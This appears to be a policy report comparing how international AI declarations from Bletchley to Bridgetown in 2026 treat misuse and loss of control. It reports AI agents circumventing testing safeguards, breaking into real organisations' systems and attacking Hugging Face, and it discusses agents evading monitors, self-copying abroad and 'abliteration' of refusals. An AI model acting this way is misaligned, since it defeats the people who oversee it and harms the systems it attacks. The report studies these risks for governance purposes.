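The French hosts wanted a larger summit with a broader agenda. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, CSIS reports, while France received more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism, and the programme covered investment, culture, the environment and inclusion. The Paris signatories noted that this was the first summit to discuss AI and energy. The broader agenda explains why new subjects were added, but it is a weaker explanation for why the old ones were dropped, since a declaration that covered observatories on jobs and energy could also have included a sentence on biological weapons.

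Supporters of the New Delhi text saw the main problem as unequal access. Its first argument is that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, described the declaration as advancing "AI for All", based on equity, access and global cooperation. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people hoped the summit would help keep the benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. A country with few data centres and poor internet connections may well see missing out on AI as a bigger danger than losing control of a model.

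But developing countries had not previously treated access and safety as alternatives. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which deals with digital divides as well as severe risks.

Other people thought catastrophic risk was too speculative to deserve so much attention. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's hostile account, *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The opinion piece from Tech Policy Press also referred to "science-fiction fears". *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, criticised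 the summit in other ways but called the declaration a "welcome shift away" from the AI safety approach.

The view that officials simply wanted to replace speculative dangers with present ones has some support on loss of control, which participants at Bletchley had considered uncertain. It does not explain the treatment of misuse, which the same participants had treated as a danger already present. Officials with that aim would have kept misuse and perhaps expanded it. Discussion of current harms was also "notably muted" in Paris, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

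National competition explains both omissions better, at least in Paris. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs", CSIS reports. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". A host courting investors has little reason to mention pathogens or loss of control in the closing statement, however strong the evidence. The leaders' own speeches, and not only critics' suspicions, support this explanation.

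Competition is less convincing as a full explanation for the New Delhi declaration, which 90 governments had to accept. The simplest guess is that the drafters avoided any subject that might lead a government, particularly the United States, to withhold its endorsement. If so, they secured the endorsements they wanted, but with a declaration that critics, according to Dawn, found too generic to protect the public.

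### The work outside the leaders' texts

The ministers at Seoul had asked to see the final version of the first International AI Safety Report before the Paris summit. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio coordinated more than a hundred contributors and published it a week before the meeting. He and his colleagues published a second edition before the New Delhi summit. The report covers both risks, but neither summit's declaration mentions it.

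In Paris, loss of control was discussed mostly at side events and seldom in front of the leaders. CSIS describes around 100 side events, some of them about frontier AI "with a particular focus on loss of human control". According to RUSI, organisations presented emerging threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were all misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

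The institute's renaming, if anything, raised the priority of misuse, since it brought a new team and closer ties with the police and intelligence side of government. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* was therefore only partly right to treat the new name as part of a general demotion of safety. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

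The press release does not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) raised it in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Citing Bengio's report, he wrote that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves", and that Britain must not ignore them as it put AI into critical infrastructure. The ministerial statement to Parliament that day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Ministers kept loss of control within the institute's remit but did not assign it a team or budget in these documents. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, currently aims to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to cover both loss of control and cross-border misuse.

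Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Its scope therefore includes foreign and open-weight models, both of which could enable cross-border misuse. Ministers promised to share the research with allies.

The international version of this work began at Seoul, where ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" to advance the science of AI safety. By November 2024, three months before Paris, they had formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, two months before New Delhi, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "Safety" as Britain had. The new name describes a method, testing. The institutes can test a model's usefulness to terrorists or its tendency to evade its operators without their governments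 having to agree on which is the greater danger. CSIS reports that China announced a counterpart to the safety institutes around the time of the Paris summit, though it works differently from the British and American ones.

Governments therefore continued to address the two risks, but through technical bodies instead of leaders' texts. The move did more harm to efforts against loss of control than to efforts against misuse, which fit easily into the ordinary work of police and defence ministries. It also left open how much of either risk a country should tolerate. The institutes' scientists can report that a new model gives an amateur real help with a pathogen, or that it hides its actions from a monitor, but they have no authority to set that limit.

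## What do the declarations of September to November 2026 say?

National leaders returned to both risks in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents under test had broken into the computers of real organisations. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for human control of frontier AI. On 9 November, governments and companies named both misuse and loss of control in the Paris Call. Neither the United States nor China had signed either text when it was published. The Paris signatories traced their work to a G7 meeting in June, where leaders had agreed on much less.

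### What the G7 agreed at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026 and discussed AI with company executives on the last day. They adopted nine joint statements, which Macron listed at the close in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026). None was about AI alone, but the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), a text on the world economy, has one paragraph on frontier models.

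In that paragraph, leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the "emerging opportunities and potential risks" of AI, including those for finance. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practices. They did not mention misuse or loss of control by name. Since the work went to finance officials and cyber specialists, they were most likely to focus on attacks on banks or networks, which are a form of misuse. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), Japanese finance minister Satsuki Katayama said in October that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an invented crisis.

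Macron described a broader understanding than the written one. He wanted to keep frontier models from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" and of people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. He said that over the following months several democracies would build a platform for agreeing on common standards. The understanding he described also concerned misuse, as well as which countries should be allowed to have the best models.

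Access to advanced AI models had become contentious days before the summit, after President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. According to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, the company responded by shutting down two models worldwide. The measure was meant to prevent misuse from abroad, but it also cut off defenders in allied countries. The leaders therefore discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries or companies use American models to strengthen their cyber defences.

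Bitter reports that leaders also agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That phrase is not in the growth statement, so it presumably comes from one of the other eight. The United States joined all nine. China is not a G7 member, and Bitter points out that a framework without it hardly represents the world.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland led the next initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders released as they gathered for the UN General Assembly. The text is about a page long. Earlier declarations described risks that "may" or "could" arise, whereas these leaders wrote that they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

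The leaders gave no names or dates, and did not say whether a person had told the systems to do these things. That detail would distinguish misuse from a control problem. The reference to testing safeguards suggests that they meant systems that had acted on their own.

Their main demand was that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they did not define these terms. On a natural reading, people should set a system's goals, see what it is doing and be able to stop it. This requires more than avoiding loss of control in the strict sense, since a system can escape oversight while its operators can still stop it.

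The leaders did not mention misuse by name. Their closest reference to it was a requirement that people develop and use AI "in line with international law". Human control does little to prevent misuse, since the person in control may be a terrorist. Governments had left both misuse and loss of control out of the two previous summit declarations, and in this one they put loss of control first.

The first of the leaders' three requests was that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. This is an odd request to make of companies, because no company can make testing mandatory for its competitors. A legislature can, but the leaders did not promise to legislate. Testing before release would also have come too late for a system that did its damage while the developer was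 still testing it.

In their second request, the leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The leaders also wanted to avoid making the benefits of AI more unequal, which had been the main concern in New Delhi. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan were among the first to join.

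The third and most ambitious request was that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Suppose the institution had set a threshold at a model's ability to copy itself to new servers and keep running without human help. If a developer found that a new model could do this, the institution would have to learn of the result, check it, and call governments to a meeting. The leaders did not specify what governments could do once they met, or who would choose the thresholds. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for thresholds by February 2025, but the Paris Statement that month contained none.

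One advantage of a capability threshold is that it works for both risks. The institution could set another threshold for models that help an amateur make a pathogen, without having to decide whether a bad actor or a misaligned system is the greater danger. But the institution could verify a result only with access to the model, and so only with the cooperation of the developer's home government. In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described frontier models as coming from "a few labs in the United States or in China".

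Neither country had signed by 22 September, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission as signatories that day, one country more than the Finnish list showed a day earlier. The same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*.

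In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the week's calls but thought the leaders had asked for too little. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, he wanted each country to act at once by licensing AI companies, imposing liability for harm, and halting recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. He also wanted countries to bar from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country can take these steps alone, without the long wait for a UN institution. But a country with no frontier developer can license only what companies sell there, which does not stop an AI agent from escaping a foreign laboratory.

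### The Security Council and the UN's scientific panel

On 23 September, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The Council, which had first met to discuss AI risks in 2023, heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company in July.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic named two main risks of global scope, misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). These are the same two risks raised at Bletchley almost three years earlier. He suggested that the Security Council start with "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models for both risks.

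As with the Seoul passage on weapons, existing treaties would make the ban fairly easy to accept but might also mean that it changes little. Common tests for loss of control would be new, but governments would first have to agree on what to measure.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called for stronger standards on disclosing incidents. But he thought the biggest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He warned against "fear-based narratives" and said his company had defended itself with AI.

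An unnamed European diplomat told Reuters that the main purpose of the meeting was to highlight AI "losing control in ways that affect international security". The diplomat gave the example of algorithms that set off a war by reacting to each other. This is a looser sense of "loss of control", because two armed forces might each still be able to switch off their own system, yet fail to do so in time.

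The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagreed about the remedy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. His position seems much closer than Kratsios's to the Call for Control, though China had not signed it.

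The Council also heard from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to give all UN members a common source of evidence. Aguirre recounts that the panel had warned two days earlier that current safeguards were "unravelling". Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and spoke of a threat that "does not respect the borders we defend", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

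According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the panel also stressed the value of testing models in local languages in a thematic paper. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member, said that models did markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If safeguards weaken in the same way, a developer who tests only in English will not know how safe a model is in much of the world.

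### From the G7 ministers to the Paris Call

By October, G7 ministers were discussing loss of control as well as misuse. On the 20th, the digital ministers met online and the French chair issued a statement that divided the risks of frontier models into two strands. The first was cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second was misuse by malicious actors, both in cyberspace and in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. This account comes from 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news article that draws on a government translation.

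The United States took part, but that does not prove it accepted the wording, because a chair's statement is the chair's account of a meeting. The ministers also considered creating a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate channels on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and diplomacy, but did not decide to do so. They agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

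Three weeks later, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Paris Call repeats a passage from the October statement almost word for word, saying that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" and that their risks are "therefore inherently global". This explanation covers both misuse and loss of control, whereas at Bletchley governments had described many AI risks as international without giving a reason.

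### The first commitment: common evaluation

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tests. The framework would focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

The wording on misuse is broader than the version ministers agreed at Seoul. It includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which the Seoul passage on weapons left out, and it is not limited to non-state actors. It would cover a government's use of AI to attack another country's power grid.

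Governments had written "issues of control" at Bletchley and "evade human oversight" at Seoul. In Paris they used the term "loss of control", still without a definition, as one example of what autonomy or misalignment could lead to. Because either one is enough, the wording also covers cases in which people gradually hand too much to an autonomous AI that is doing what they asked.

The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. At present, one institute may report that a model failed a test that another institute never ran, or ran differently. A standard format would make such results comparable. The repository's usefulness depends on which findings are left out, and the signatories did not agree on who decides which are sensitive. Results on pathogens and cyberattacks are likely to be the most sensitive.

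### The second commitment: responsibility, shutdowns and harm across borders

Under the second commitment, everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The effect of this promise depends on the country, because it requires nothing where the authorities have not set or recognised any standards.

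In the Call's most concrete promise, developers committed to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down models "within their control", including models still in training or used only inside the company. This goes beyond the Call for Control, whose leaders had asked for tests before release. A model can do harm before any customer has access to it, for instance if an agent in training gains access to the internet.

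Developers promised to have a shutdown mechanism, but they did not promise to use it in any particular circumstances. The Paris Call also contains no thresholds, whereas in the Seoul commitments companies had promised to stop if they could not bring a risk below their own threshold.

The other limit is the phrase "within their control". A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but not an open-weight model that someone has downloaded, a stolen copy, or an agent that has copied itself to rented machines abroad. The mechanism could prevent a loss of control if the developer acts early, but the promise does not cover a system that is already out of the developer's reach.

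The developers acknowledged that open-weight models are open to "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They agreed that it was important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but did not say how. The compromise is understandable, since Hugging Face was a signatory and its chief executive had just told the Security Council that open models were important tools.

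Developers also committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practice. Companies that already let outsiders test their models don't have to change anything, and companies that don't allow such testing may not have to start.

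Governments addressed cross-border harm in a single sentence, where they recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". In the earlier example, a man uses a foreign company's chatbot to disable a waterworks in a third country. The owners of the waterworks might want compensation from the company, but they would have to establish which country's courts could hear the claim and whose law would apply. The same questions arise if an agent damages the waterworks on its own, so the sentence covers loss of control as well as misuse.

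It does not answer them. It recognises a need but does not promise a law, let alone the same law in every country. Governments also said they wanted clarity both to protect the people harmed and to give companies "legal certainty". These aims can conflict, since a low cap on damages would give companies certainty but leave the waterworks with most of the bill.

### The third commitment: reporting incidents

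The signatories' third commitment was to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They saw value in classifying incidents in the same way and in sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other signs that serious harm may be coming. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two.

They did not define an "AI control incident". The term most naturally means an event in which a system acts outside its operators' control, even briefly. This is a much lower bar than loss of control, which is by definition extremely costly or impossible to reverse. The bar should be lower because nobody can learn much from reports of an event that severe. Reports of agents that got past a monitor and were caught an hour later might help other developers fix the same weakness.

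The missing definition matters most for cases like that one. A developer that stops an agent within an hour could call it a serious control incident, a software bug or a successful test of its safeguards, and only the first description would clearly warrant a report. Even then, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments committed more firmly to offering whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. An employee might use these channels to report an incident that the employer had decided was not serious.

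### Signatures and enforcement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. Britain appears as a signatory on the Dutch list of 10 November, although it had refused to sign the Paris Statement of February 2025.

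On 11 November, two days after the Call, G7 foreign ministers issued their own statement in Paris. They warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). The United States, a G7 member, seems to find it easier to join warnings about misuse there than in a new declaration with a wider membership.

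According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks a way to enforce its commitments. The text supports this complaint, since it contains no deadlines or penalties and gives nobody the power to suspend a model. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Supporters can reply that the Call is a declaration and that governments can still turn it into law. But without dates, it will be hard to tell when a signatory has failed to do so.

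On 23 November, Macron argued that companies' access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles, according to dpa-AFX. This could put pressure on Google and Meta, which want to sell in Europe whatever Washington thinks of the Call. It would also make a voluntary text close to a legal requirement, and governments would need laws to do that.

Aguirre had wanted to exclude companies that fail to meet safety requirements, whereas Macron spoke of companies agreeing to principles. A company could agree to all of the principles and change nothing, because they are full of phrases such as "as appropriate". Market access would be a strong incentive only if governments first decided what counts as compliance.

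More governments joined both texts after their release. Gill gave new totals shortly before 23 November, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. On 23 November, Macron gave slightly higher totals for the Paris Call. The first counts for the Paris Call differ on companies as well as countries. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that Stanciuc includes.

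| Text | Date of count | Governments | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September | 20 and the European Commission | none | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Call for Control | 22 September | 21 and the Commission | none | Stanciuc |
| Call for Control | shortly before 23 November | 32 and the Commission | none | HeadTopics |
| Paris Call | 10 November | 6 | 10 | Stanciuc |
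| Paris Call | 10 November | 9 | 9 | Government.nl |
| Paris Call | shortly before 23 November | 17 | 10 | HeadTopics |
| Paris Call | 23 November | 18 leaders | 11 | dpa-AFX |

### The call from Bridgetown

Macron made his proposal in a video message to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. Gill told Goldberg that the organisers were responding to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and taken actions that did not match the goals people had given them. In September, 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches, up from about 50 a year earlier.

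António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At his closing press conference, he asked them only to begin discussions. Gill had already said that the framework would be a structure to help countries build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation.

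Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists the proposed contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need it. Guterres also wanted countries to report serious incidents across borders. None of these items is specific to misuse or loss of control. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted comparable assessments and shared terminology, not a single model for every country.

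The emphasis on support sets Bridgetown apart from Paris. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A warning that an agent is attacking banks is of little use to a country with nobody to act on it. Guterres had proposed a fund to build such capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the hosts named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

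Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, drew two practical conclusions from the Paris sentence on cross-border harm. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an off switch to cut access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

Liability would help a small country more than the switch would. Barbados could use the switch if a model it bought began to misbehave in its hospitals or tax office. But an agent attacking a Barbadian bank from servers in another country would keep running, because the switch would only cut off customers in Barbados. To stop the agent, Barbados would need help from the agent's developer or from the government of the country where the servers are.

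The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had made a commitment there. The hosts had not planned to negotiate a joint text, so participants could attend without committing to anything.

### Britain's plan for the G20

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI risked advancing beyond human control. Controlling it will be the main aim of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he hopes the group will sign a "Manchester compact" at its summit that November, according to an Associated Press report from WSOC-TV (2026). He cited the AI Security Institute, which thinks, but is not certain, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee it.

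Burnham set out four principles: humans must control AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong; developers must be open with governments and the public; independent experts must provide oversight; and the technology must stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The first addresses loss of control and the last addresses misuse. Openness and independent oversight would help governments check on both.

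The "bad actors" principle is the one most likely to cause disagreement in the G20. Macron spoke at Evian of keeping frontier models from authoritarian regimes, and China is a G20 member. Every member can agree that terrorists are bad actors, but if the compact also covers states, some members will suspect that it is aimed at them. Limiting it to criminals and terrorists would leave out attacks by governments.

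The principle of human control has a better chance with Beijing. President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The American position is less promising for Burnham. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. G20 innovation ministers, meeting under the American presidency, agreed on 2 September that governments should limit new rules to filling gaps in existing ones, according to Jiji Press' *AI開発規制を抑制=G20イノベーション相会議*. Burnham could argue that the lack of rules on loss of control is such a gap, but he would have to persuade an administration that has rejected international control of AI altogether.

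## How do the United States and China describe the two risks?

China's government has named both risks in its policy texts since 2023. The Trump administration writes mostly about misuse, which it often blames on Chinese models, and has said little about loss of control except in the armed forces. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to alert each other to serious incidents, but they have not agreed on what counts as misuse or what it means to keep AI under human control.

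### China's own texts

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before his government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In the initiative, China asked countries to work together against the "misuse and malicious use" of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. It also asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

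The passage on misuse names only non-state actors as perpetrators. In another passage, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social order. A foreign government could do these things, but so could a newspaper or a group of exiles. The governments at Bletchley also expressed concern about disinformation, but they did not mention social order.

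China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance that Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, uses "loss of control" in two senses. One of its principles is to prevent a loss of control that could threaten human survival. The framework also applies the term to AI models spreading knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In this sense, the authorities lose control of dangerous knowledge and terrorists might obtain it, which most other governments would call misuse. A Chinese official could therefore support work on "loss of control" with weapons proliferation in mind, while a foreign counterpart is thinking of an AI agent that nobody can shut down.

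### American texts and the president's statements

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns that misuse of the most powerful AI systems might pose new national security risks, in cyberattacks and the development of CBRN weapons. It calls for government scientists to test for these risks, and for tests of Chinese models, including for censorship.

The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on research, though its concern there is malfunctions. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which the plan describes as an obstacle to using AI in defence.

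Trump has been more dismissive than his officials. He called warnings of catastrophic risk a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. On 22 September 2026 he promised the UN General Assembly that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, before his talks with Xi, he wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*.

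The Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecutes federal crimes, so this guardrail, taken literally, addresses only misuse, and only after the harm has occurred. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses AI to attack a hospital, and perhaps a company that was reckless, but they cannot charge an AI agent that attacks the hospital on its own.

### From nuclear weapons to a general dialogue

The United States and China first agreed on a form of human control in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (War on the Rocks, 2026).

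This understanding requires a person to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A government could honour it and still lose control of an AI agent in a civilian laboratory. It also does not cover AI tools that only give advice, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI analysis would still comply with the 2024 wording. War on the Rocks points out that an early-warning system might falsely report signs of an attack, and that some language models lean towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

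Little cooperation followed. Officials had met in Geneva earlier in 2024, but the meeting stalled because the two sides' political and technical representatives did not match, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

The leaders returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced there that the countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments. Whereas Bessent had spoken of safety, Guo said the dialogue was meant to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's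 *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Neither man specified the risks. According to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Before the summit, analysts quoted in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* named autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons as shared concerns. Most of these are misuse risks. Autonomous weapons are harder to classify, because a commander may deploy one on purpose and it may then attack the wrong people.

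The vagueness was typical of the summit. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' general accounts and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. She called this a "mutually useful ambiguity".

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the governments had announced few details of the dialogue by July. Officials in both countries had become more worried since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, with export controls excluded from the talks. Their agenda covers misuse well, but reliability failures are much less serious than loss of control.

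Each side also had reasons to suspect the other's motives. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat quoted by Chow, favoured talks partly because they would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected more curbs on Chinese AI.

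Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Hindustan Times reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed its trade negotiators had held their first talks with the United States on AI. Trade negotiators can agree to set up a telephone line, but they are poorly placed to discuss how to test whether a model evades its monitor.

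### The two accounts of the September summit

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, and both governments published accounts. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. The official Chinese account appears in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua also issued a list of eight outcomes, which NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* summarises. The table compares what these documents contain on AI.

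| Subject | American fact sheet, quoted by The Korea Times | Chinese account, from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone | Chinese list of outcomes, summarised by NDTV Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence" | "AI" | artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | "exchange views on risks and benefits" | "exchange views on its risks and benefits" | exchange views on risks and benefits |
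| Misuse | none | "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" | none reported |
| Human control | none | "AI must be kept under human control" | none reported |
| Incidents | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | none | a channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next round | by November 2026 | none | November |

The Chinese account reports what Xi told Trump, including his positions that misuse should be prevented and AI kept under human control. The American fact sheet mentions neither risk, but it lists what the two leaders agreed, so it is better compared with China's list of outcomes. The two lists match closely, and neither includes the two risks. The difference between the Chinese account and the fact sheet therefore doesn't show that only China cared about them.

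The Chinese account of Trump's response differs from his own remarks. In the Chinese version, reported in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. In the same remarks, reported in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he said both that the talks on the subject had been lengthy and that the leaders had not spent much time on it.

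The Chinese phrase in Xi's remarks, as reproduced by Sputnik, is 滥用恶用, which joins a word for improper or excessive use to a word for malicious use. The English translation, "misuse and abuse," obscures this distinction because the two words sound like synonyms. The first Chinese word can cover a hospital that relies too heavily on a chatbot, which would not be "intentional misuse" in the Bletchley sense.

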